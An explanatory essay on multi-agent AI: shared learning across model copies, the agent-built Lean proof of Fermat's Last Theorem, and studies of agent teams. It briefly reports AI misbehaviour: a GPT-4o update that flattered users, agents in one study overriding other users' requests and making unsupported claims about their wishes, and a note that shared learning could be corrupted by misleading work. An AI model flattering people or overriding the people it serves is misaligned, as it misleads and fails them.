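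A more promising approach for language models is self-distillation, which can turn a note into a change in the weights. One copy of a model sees a worked example, and training adjusts a second copy, which doesn't see it, until it responds as the first one does. The second copy then no longer needs the example. Because the model learns from answers close to those it would have given anyway, training is less likely to change its weights in ways that damage other skills. *Why Self-Distillation Is Taking Over LLM Post-Training* describes two versions from January 2026. A group at MIT designed one for continual learning and reported that a model could learn several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. The other, from ETH Zurich, reached the same accuracy as a standard reinforcement learning method six times faster.

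In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights directly. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, describes how the model studied its failures on mathematics problems, found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes thinks people may look back on the paper as a turning point. However, the edit seems to have helped the model finish its answers, which is much easier than teaching it new facts or skills.

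Even if these methods work well, letting every copy learn separately would be expensive. Hinton says brains also have "fast weights", temporary changes in connection strength that hold recent experience. For example, someone who hears the word "cucumber" will recognise it more easily through noise five minutes later. Today's models lack fast weights, a gap Hinton was still pointing out in a fireside chat reported by Workday. In the Sana interview, he explains that computers process many people's requests together because the requests all use the same weights, and that separate temporary changes for each person would make this impossible.

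Letting each copy learn separately would also take much more memory. Copies need little extra memory partly because they don't learn separately and so can share one set of weights. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, while an agent's record of a long job might take 10 gigabytes, so giving each agent its own full set of weights would take about 150 times as much memory per agent. Engineers can reduce this by giving each agent a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest unchanged, but a small set can't hold as much.

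Privacy is another obstacle to sharing weight changes. A copy that works for a law firm will see confidential documents. If its weight changes went into the shared average, another customer's copy might later reproduce parts of those documents. The firm can delete a file of notes, but one client's secrets would be hard to find and remove from a trillion weights. A developer could keep each customer's changes separate, but then copies working for different customers would not share what they learn.

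Shared learning would also spread mistakes to every copy at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after training that relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. A model that changed every hour would leave much less time for testing. Anyone who wanted to corrupt it could also try by giving it misleading work.

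### More knowledge from far more data

Hinton often compares a model's size with how much knowledge it has. Fortune (2023) reports that the largest chatbots then had about one trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain. Yet a chatbot has far more knowledge than a person. In an interview transcribed by Digital Scholarship, Hinton takes this to suggest that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

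A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that the chatbot has read more. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by age 20, or roughly 290 million tokens. A model that trains on 20 trillion tokens gets about 70,000 times as much. If it knows thousands of times more than a person, as Hinton estimates, it has learned less from each token than the person did. This comparison leaves out what people learn from sight, touch and action, but a child still needs very little text to become fluent.

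Brains have little experience for their number of connections, and models have the opposite problem. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain has around 40,000 connections for every second of its life and has to learn as much as it can from each experience. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data has 20 tokens for each weight, so it has to fit a lot of knowledge into few connections. Hinton's comparison shows that models do this well, but not that they would learn faster than people from the same experience.

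Training takes a lot of data, but a model that has absorbed thousands of specialities can notice connections between them without anyone having to bring the specialists together. In the Sana interview, Hinton describes asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both involve chain reactions, at very different scales of time and energy.

Copies that share what they learn can make up for slow learning if there is enough experience to divide among them. Suppose a person needs a year to learn a job, and a model needs a thousand times as much practice. One copy working at human speed would take a thousand years. A thousand copies that shared perfectly would take one year, and a million would take about nine hours. Something close to this could happen in customer service, where a million copies can talk to a million customers at once and soon find out whether they helped.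 But if the copies were making investments that take ten years to pay off, they would have to wait ten years for the first results, however many copies there were.

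## A thousand AI agents and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Copies that work on formal mathematics get much faster feedback than copies that make investments, because a computer can check a proof soon after they write it. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used this feedback to write the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September. Two months later, the company reported that a team of 1,000 agents had produced such a proof again in 28.7 hours.

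The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. A reviewer's question then exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair with help from a former student, Richard Taylor. The proof published in 1995 is 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026). The agents' job was therefore to formalise an argument that people had already found.

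### What formalising a proof involves

Formalising a proof means writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents used Lean, a programming language made for this. A proof written for people skips steps that an expert can fill in and cites earlier papers for many of its results. In Lean, every step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms of mathematics or from something that already has a Lean proof.

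To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author first has to define an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. The author then takes two even numbers, k + k and m + m, and gives k + m as the number whose double is their sum. Lean checks that (k + k) + (m + m) equals (k + m) + (k + m), which requires the rules for reordering additions. Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, already covers basic facts like these. It lacked much of the modern number theory behind Wiles's proof, so the agents had to build that themselves.

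Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so an agent that leaves out a condition may validly prove the wrong statement. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements matched their intended meaning. This was a small problem for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the final statement is one line that anyone who knows some Lean can read. An odd intermediate statement does no harm if it still helps to prove that line.

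### How dozens of agents divided the work

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They recovered after the team moved them to a platform called Prove2Me. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, had designed the platform with collaborators at Columbia University.

Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, which lets agents divide a hard theorem like this:

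1. An agent takes a theorem T that is too hard to prove directly and writes two easier statements, A and B, that should together imply it.
2. The agent writes a Lean proof of T that uses A and B as if they already had proofs. Lean checks that T really does follow from them.
3. A and B become open tasks in a shared graph, where any agent can prove them or split them again.
4. Once agents have proved both, the platform marks T as proved.

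Stating results before proving them removes a lot of serial work. If 50 results each depend on the one before and each takes a day to prove, proving them in order takes 50 days. But if agents can write down all 50 statements first, 50 agents can prove the whole chain in a day. Most of the remaining serial work is finding the right statements, and one false statement can ruin the plan for everything that depends on it.

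According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, two of the deepest parts of the argument were still incomplete on the evening of the run's eleventh day. An agent then proved the last remaining statement, which completed both parts and the theorem itself within seconds.

The platform also keeps agents from delaying one another. In earlier projects, agents edited a shared set of files, and a change to one result forced Lean to recheck everything that depended on it. Their changes had to go through a single queue, which Chen and colleagues describe as the bottleneck for large teams. Prove2Me compiles each proof separately. It also attaches a plain-language description to each theorem, so that agents can search for results they need instead of proving them again. The agents share all this through text and code, without any change to their weights.

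The agents wrote about 6 billion output tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, along with about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. People supplied the one-line goal and occasional advice on priorities, such as asking the agents to finish proving one of Barry Mazur's theorems soon. These people wrote none of the mathematics, though the agents adapted 106 files from earlier human projects.

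Epoch AI equates one person's thinking in a working day with 240,000 tokens, so 6 billion tokens amount to about 100 years of one person's thinking. GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on software tasks. If the agents were as wordy, the figure would fall to between 3 and 33 years.

### Mistakes and duplicated effort

Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma. Another agent calculated a case that the reviewer had only argued about, and found a counterexample before any agent had built on the lemma. The second check was useful because it used a different method, even though both agents were copies of the same model and might have missed the same error. If both had missed it, the agents would have wasted time, but Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false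 lemma.

The agents were worse at judging how long things would take. One agent estimated that a step in the argument would take "weeks", but another finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mainly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. In the other direction, an agent noticed that a lemma estimated to take days depended on a theorem expected to take months. A shared list of open tasks limits the damage from bad estimates, because agents that finish early can take another task.

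Agents still duplicated each other's work even with the platform. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with human work in Lean. By Claude's count, roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Keeping the proofs separate had prevented conflicts, but it also made it easy for each agent to write its own copy of a lemma. The resulting proof takes a lot of work to maintain. After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs.

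### The run with a thousand agents

For the November experiment, Anthropic replaced Prove2Me with general tools and used an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and the helpers to expect assignments from it, but otherwise left them to organise themselves.

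Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own branch of the code, and could ask to merge that branch into a shared main version. A grader checked the proofs submitted there. The agents used an ordinary SQL database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Such a database can handle many simultaneous changes, so when two agents try to claim the same task, it can assign the task to one and show the other that it is taken. Anthropic isolated the agents from the internet and monitored their actions.

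Larger teams also needed more infrastructure. When Anthropic ran teams on a single shared machine, the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart.

The thousand agents finished about nine times faster than the first team. They used a third as many output tokens, or about 2 billion, and their proof was a seventh as long. But their team was at least ten times larger, so the gain from adding agents was smaller than the ninefold speedup suggests. The first team averaged about 6,300 tokens a second and the second about 19,000, so the speedup came from writing three times as fast and needing a third as many tokens.

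The second rate is 19 tokens per second for each agent, while Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 55 to 69. The average agent probably spent most of its time reading or waiting, either for Lean or for a useful task.

The second team also had a lot of help that the first did not. Anthropic gave it the theorem and 59 milestones to prove, along with the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of organising such a proof. The second team also used a newer model, so the two runs can't show how much of the saving came from having more agents.

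### The human project

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads the human effort to formalise the theorem in Lean. He has £1 million of public money from October 2024 to September 2029, or £200,000 a year. That pays for only a few researchers, so the project also depends on contributions from other mathematicians.

| | First AI proof | Second AI proof | Buzzard's project |
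|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Dozens of agents | 1,000 agents | A small funded effort with outside contributors |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | Five years of funding, about two of them gone by September 2026 |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion | Not applicable |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | Still being written |
| Goal | The whole proof | The whole proof | A reduction to results known in the 1980s, in a form people can use |

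Buzzard compiled the first AI proof and confirmed that it checks out. In the Xena blog's *FLT* (2026), he writes that the proof goes much further than he had promised his funders, since he had planned to assume the older results for now. He adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from it about the theorem, which he was already 99.9% sure was correct. For him, the interesting result is that a group of AIs can formalise thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days.

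Buzzard's project has other aims that the agents didn't try to meet. Its members are adding general definitions and theorems to Mathlib, where people review every change, and writing a guide to a more modern version of the proof. The agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases they needed. Their files have almost no explanation for readers, and more than 900 of them exceed Mathlib's length limit. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough to build on, but the repairs after the software update suggest that building on this one would take a lot of upkeep.

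Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million. If output tokens cost $50 per million, 6 billion tokens would cost $300,000. The agents also had to read instructions, files and error messages, which could make the bill several times larger. Chen and colleagues report that earlier projects with tens of thousands of agents had five-figure budgets. One of those teams formalised a 500-page graduate textbook in about a week.

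The AI collective was far faster than a small research project at finishing the proof, but no better at producing mathematics that other people can read and reuse. That takes judgment about what readers want, and Lean can't check for it.

### Why this task suits a large team

Lean keeps small errors from adding up. Suppose each of the 29,511 theorems had a 99.9% chance of being correct and nobody checked them. The chance that all were correct would be 0.999 to the power of 29,511, which is less than one in a trillion. With Lean, the proof is as reliable as the checking software, however many mistakes the agents make. Anthropic also ran the whole proof through a second, independent checker in case the first had a bug.

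Most work in large organisations has no such test. A company that divides a product launch into 30,000 tasks discovers many mistakes only when the parts come together, and some only when customers complain.

The other advantage was the existing proof. Agents could split the theorem into sensible parts because mathematicians had spent 30 years explaining and simplifying Wiles's argument. For an unsolved problem, nobody knows which intermediate statements are true, let alone which would help, so a thousand agents could prove thousands of lemmas without getting closer to the answer.

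### Larger teams or better models

AI also produced new mathematics in autumn 2026. At least one of the main discoveries was probably due mostly to better individual models, while large teams of agents seem to matter more for writing out and checking very long proofs.

The clearest case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that the time any method takes to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n, and Claude refuted it by finding a method whose time does not. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts.

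Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the core of the method with 14 million output tokens and no human input. That is about 1/430 of the tokens used for the first Fermat proof. At 60 tokens a second, a single copy could produce that much output in under three days, and by Epoch AI's measure it equals less than three months of one person's thinking. The figure doesn't show how many copies took part and may leave out failed attempts, but an output this small didn't require a huge team.

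OpenAI announced a refutation by its own model at the same time. Two companies are unlikely to have found the same special way of organising agents in the same month, so the coincidence suggests that the best models had become good enough to solve the problem. Recent human research may have helped both, since Anthropic's paper cites related work from as late as 2026. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post, both companies released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. This second coincidence supports the same conclusion, though it isn't evidence of the size of either team.

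Copies had a larger role in checking. Models wrote the Lean version of Anthropic's refutation, and other instances of the same models reviewed it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Models also compared the Lean version with the printed one. Lean can't do that comparison, so errors shared by the copies could matter there.

The Fermat proofs are the best evidence that organisation matters. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind Prove2Me, concludes that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The lab has an interest in that conclusion, but the early attempts did fail until the agents had the platform. The November team succeeded without it, which suggests that a better model can make up for less specialised tools, at least when someone provides the milestones.

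The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a harder case to assess. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. The company didn't expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis. Having a team was not enough for Claude to prove it in August, since the work already involved a team of agents, 13 of which checked the others' results, according to a summary by the software company ZenML.

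Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that a mathematician contributed through much of the work, so neither a better model nor a larger team fully explains the result.

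The proof has 17 million lines of Lean. If each line takes ten tokens, one copy writing 60 tokens a second would need about a month just to write it out. Many copies probably shared the writing, unless a program generated much of the text. Harrison Dupré (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, gives the length as more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading one page every five minutes would need over ten years of full-time work to finish.

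## Tests of many agents against one

The two Fermat runs differed in too many ways to show how much the extra agents added. A better test keeps the model fixed and changes only the number of agents or the way they organise their work. It should also let a single agent use as many tokens as the whole team. Otherwise the team may win only because it used more tokens.

### Dividing one budget among several agents

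Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a large test of this kind, with 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of small team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
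- In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also message each other.

Every arrangement had the same tools, the same prompts and the same total budget for reasoning. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | About 55% | 63.1% |
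| Web research | 31.8% | About 21% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | About 56% | 62.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Decentralised teams scored slightly higher than a single agent on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average effect of using a team was almost zero (−0.3%).

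The financial tasks were easy to divide among agents. One could study the news about a company while another read its filings and a third looked at its operations. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and tended to cover each thinly.

The Minecraft tasks can't be usefully divided among agents. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the item. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had substantial work to do. The agents' messages to each other used tokens that a single agent could have used for the task.

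The average budget was 4,800 tokens per attempt, about ten minutes of human thinking at 8.3 tokens a second. A single agent took about 7 turns, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44, so on an equal budget they would have roughly 670, 170 and 110 tokens per turn respectively. A team with a million tokens would use a much smaller share of them on messages, so the losses in the table may exaggerate how much working together would hurt performance on large projects.

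It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues report that centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, though overall success rates were nearly the same. That can't happen if both used the same number of tokens. The token count in the per-thousand figure may include text that agents reread. If so, the teams used more computing than the single agent and still gained nothing on average.

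Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of a task's problems. The rule fits most of their results, but its statistical support weakened when they accounted for similarities between problems from the same benchmark. If the rule holds, teams would become less useful on any given task as models improve, and would always be most useful on tasks near the limit of what one agent can do.

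In separate runs with up to nine agents, the older model Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank beyond five. These models were trained to work alone and got their instructions for teamwork from a prompt. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will instead train models to cooperate.

### How mistakes spread through a team

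In the paper, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the record of what the agents did. Independent agents could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because the single agent already failed more than half the time. Measured by final answers, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

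The order of the four arrangements still makes sense. Independent agents don't check each other's work, so their mistakes go straight into the combined answer. A coordinator sees all the results and can notice when two conflict or one leaves something out. Centralised teams forgot relevant facts in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16 to 25% for single agents. More channels of communication led to other failures, such as misread messages and two agents taking the same job. These affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

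When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams, the teams with strong workers beat those with a strong coordinator. A firm like the one Patel imagines might therefore gain more from copying its engineers than from copying its chief executive.

### Newer models and what teams cost

Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, tested six multi-agent systems and a single agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the same ten benchmarks. At most one of the six beat the single agent on average, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points lower. They also cost more to run, so a shortage of tokens can't explain their lower scores.

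GPT-4.1 is old by the standards of late 2026. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) covers two much newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each built 50 web applications, both alone and as the leader of a team with up to five helpers working at once. The score is the share of tests that the finished application passed.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score, alone | Score, team | Cost per app, alone | Cost per app, team | Minutes, alone | Minutes, team |
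|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 75 | 174 |

Only the first difference in score, 7.3 points, was statistically significant, and it isn't a comparison at equal cost. The table allows a rough comparison at equal cost. A single GPT-6 Sol agent's score rose from 77.6% to 89.0% as its cost rose from $1.22 to $4.82. If its score rises by the same amount with each doubling of cost, it would reach about 85% for $3.07, which matches the team's score at that cost. The single agent would probably have taken around 26 minutes, though, while the team took 12. On this evidence, the team was faster than a single agent at the same cost but didn't score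 higher.

Claude's teams weren't even faster than a single agent. The lead agent usually planned how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves, each waiting for the one before to finish. Most of the extra cost came from rereading, since every helper keeps its own record of the specification and its work so far. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports other tests in which teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent for equivalent work.

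The philosopher Toby Ord has expressed the trade-off between speed and total token use as a formula. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well. Each member used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could finish in half the time. More generally, if each of n agents uses t tokens, the team does as well as one agent that uses n^λ × t tokens, where λ is between 0 and 1. Ord estimates that ten agents do as well as one agent that uses three to five times as many tokens as each of them, which puts λ between about 0.48 and 0.70.

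A team of 1,000 agents would match a single agent that used 27 to 125 times as many tokens as one team member. The team would use 8 to 37 times as many tokens in total as the single agent, but finish 27 to 125 times sooner. This extrapolates the formula well beyond a team of four, and larger teams may behave differently.

It also assumes that one agent can keep using more tokens. In an online comment, Ord guesses that a single agent's progress slows once it has filled its context and must rely on summaries, which would make large teams look better by comparison. But single agents are getting better at long tasks. Tillman (2026) writes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when given far more computing per task than they used in training.

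Another way to choose a team's size is to find the number of agents at which each uses the fewest tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), that number was around eight for building web applications. Each new agent took over some of the others' work, but beyond eight the time spent coordinating outweighed this benefit. Total token use kept rising with every agent added, so a smaller team would be cheaper, though a customer in a hurry might still want a larger one.

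### Repeated attempts and recognising a right answer

The simplest use of many agents needs no cooperation. They all try the same problem, and one success is enough. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and 1,000 copies try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 5,000 copies, it is over 99%.

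The calculation requires p to be above zero on the problem in question, and an average success rate may not show whether it is. Suppose a model solves 10% of the problems in a test. If it has a 10% chance on each problem, ten attempts raise its score to 65%. If it always solves the same 10% and never solves the rest, no number of attempts raises its score. Real models fall between these cases, because copies share many of their errors.

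Someone also has to pick out the right answer. If p = 0.001, a thousand attempts produce on average one right answer and 999 wrong ones. Choosing among them at random gives a 0.1% chance of being right, the same as a single attempt. If a reviewer accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong answers get through with the right one, so about 90% of accepted answers are wrong. For about 90% to be right instead, the reviewer could accept only one in 10,000 wrong answers. A proof checker can be that accurate, but a person skimming business plans can't.

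Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and 25% give the most popular wrong one, a large enough group will almost certainly choose correctly. If the percentages are reversed, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

A good test is even more valuable if it can check part of the job. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right half the time. An attempt at the whole task succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, so one success takes about 10,000 steps. If the agents can check each step before moving on, they need about two tries per step, or 20 in all. A single agent could use the same method, because the gain comes from checking. Having more agents mainly allows several tries at a step to happen at once.

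How agents are organised can matter much more than how many there are. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a system that worked in phases solved 18 (78%). A simple system tended to stick to one line of reasoning, while the phased system explored alternatives and then had a team check each promising answer. These success rates don't account for token use, which is probably higher for a system that explores and checks more. With only 23 problems, the exact sizes of the gains are also uncertain.

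When agents search software for security flaws, it is also enough for one of them to find a flaw, and others can confirm it. In an experiment for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects and discussed their findings on a shared forum. A separate agent judged whether each flaw was new and real. A Chinese account of the experiments, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* by 冷眸 (2026), reports that the coordinating agents, using Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws with about 27 million output tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with about 6.5 million.

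The coordinating agents found about three times as many flaws per token, mainly because they chose to search more of the code. About half of their findings were in places the separate agents had no instructions to look. Within the same code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, and the coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. Over time, the coordinating agents also built tools and specialised. Anthropic expects this to give coordination a real lead as models improve.

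### Tasks as networks of dependent steps

In most projects, some steps depend on others and some can be done at the same time. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network in which each step can start only when the earlier steps it builds on are finished. Whenever an agent runs out of work, a coordinator sends a new agent to a step that is ready to start. Chai measures success by the share of steps completed and by the value of the best result found.

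The model's settings limit how much extra agents can speed up the work. A typical network has 723 steps in 17 layers. A step takes 1 unit of time in the first layer, rising evenly to 10 in the last. Reaching the last layer requires a chain of 17 steps, one from each layer, which takes 17 × 5.5 = 93.5 units. Most steps lie nearer the start, where they are shorter, and one agent would need about 3,000 units to do them all. So no number of agents could finish the network more than about 32 times faster than one agent (3,000/93.5). This is Amdahl's law applied to a network, and it assumes that coordination takes no time.

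The best result benefits even less. Near the start, about five in six new steps improve on the step they build on, but in the last layer only about one in three does. The best result usually comes near the end of a long chain, so a team that quickly completes the wide early layers has finished most of the steps without reaching the best result.

Chai's model also gives a reason to start over. Only about one network in six contains a result worth at least 0.95, on a scale where a typical network's best is 0.83. By the formula for repeated attempts, ten separate networks have an 84% chance of containing at least one such result. Ten teams that begin with different ideas may therefore beat one team ten times as large, if they explore far enough to find the best results.

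Chai fitted the shape of the networks to two real searches, one for a way to train a language model and one for a way to train an image generator. Other tasks would give different limits. The maximum speed-up is 1 for the Minecraft wall, where the network is a single chain, and 10,000 for 10,000 unrelated customer complaints. Chai concludes that, under suitable conditions, a simulation can roughly estimate the best structure for a team and how the team's results will grow as it gets larger.

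### Sharing information and reaching agreement

Anthropic tested how well agents pool what they know by giving each one only part of the information needed to choose the best option. Most groups combined it poorly. According to 冷眸, even the best setup chose correctly only about 85% of the time, which was worse than one agent with all the information. Telling agents to be more sceptical made them reject correct objections, while leaving them open-minded made them easier to manipulate. Anthropic found that agents do much better when one uses another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear reply, than when they deal with each other as equals.

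Agents that serve different people have a harder problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in four simulated settings where several users share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped with the shared budget. For the food orders, the best fix was to stop agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which worked better than retrying.

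Agents seem to reach agreement more easily than they share information. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment on groups of up to 1,000 agents, which Giordano De Marzo and colleagues published in August 2026. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

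Most models tended to choose the more popular option, so a small lead could grow until all the agents agreed. All ten models followed the same mathematical pattern, which physicists also use to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up in one direction. The only number that differed between models was the strength of the pull towards the majority.

Above a certain group size, agreement became extremely unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size in the experiment. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, which suggests that today's models could do so in much larger ones, though the experiment included none of them.

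De Marzo says the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place" but don't show agents working together on complex tasks. Following the majority lets a group settle on a shared convention, such as a file format, and does no harm when any option would do. But it can do harm when one option is right and only a few agents know it, because the group ignores what those agents know. De Marzo warns that conformity alone can lead a group of well-behaved agents into a stable state that none of their developers wanted.

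### A champion against a crowd, and ten forecasters against ten bots

A well-known human case of one mind against a crowd is a 1999 chess game. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. Some 50,000 people voted on the other side's moves, with about a day to decide on each. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

Kasparov won even though the crowd had far more thinking time in total. When 50,000 average players vote on a move, they don't look any further ahead than one average player does. But Kasparov said that he put more effort into this game than into any other, so the crowd played much better than most of its members could. It managed this through organisation. Four young experts recommended moves, and many voters followed one of them, Irina Krush, who studied the positions in depth with other strong players online. One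 game can't show how often the crowd would have lost, but it shows that a large group can play far above the level of its typical member and still lose to one much better player.

In summer 2026, in a more recent contest, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best forecasting bots. Ben Wilson reported in December that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Because both teams had ten members, the tie can't show whether adding bots helps. The lead probably shrank because the bots got better, since a few more forecasts from the old ones would have repeated many of the same errors.

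### Whether a million agents would amount to superintelligence

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that extra agents add much more speed than intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he examines, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as teams grow and may stop altogether. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design ever better AIs, assume far larger gains. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless someone finds a much better way to divide such problems up. He accepts that there is less evidence than he would like and that new results could change his conclusion.

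The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa is more hopeful. In *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026), he argues that the frontier for AI models is "what a colony of them can accomplish together", rather than what each can do alone.

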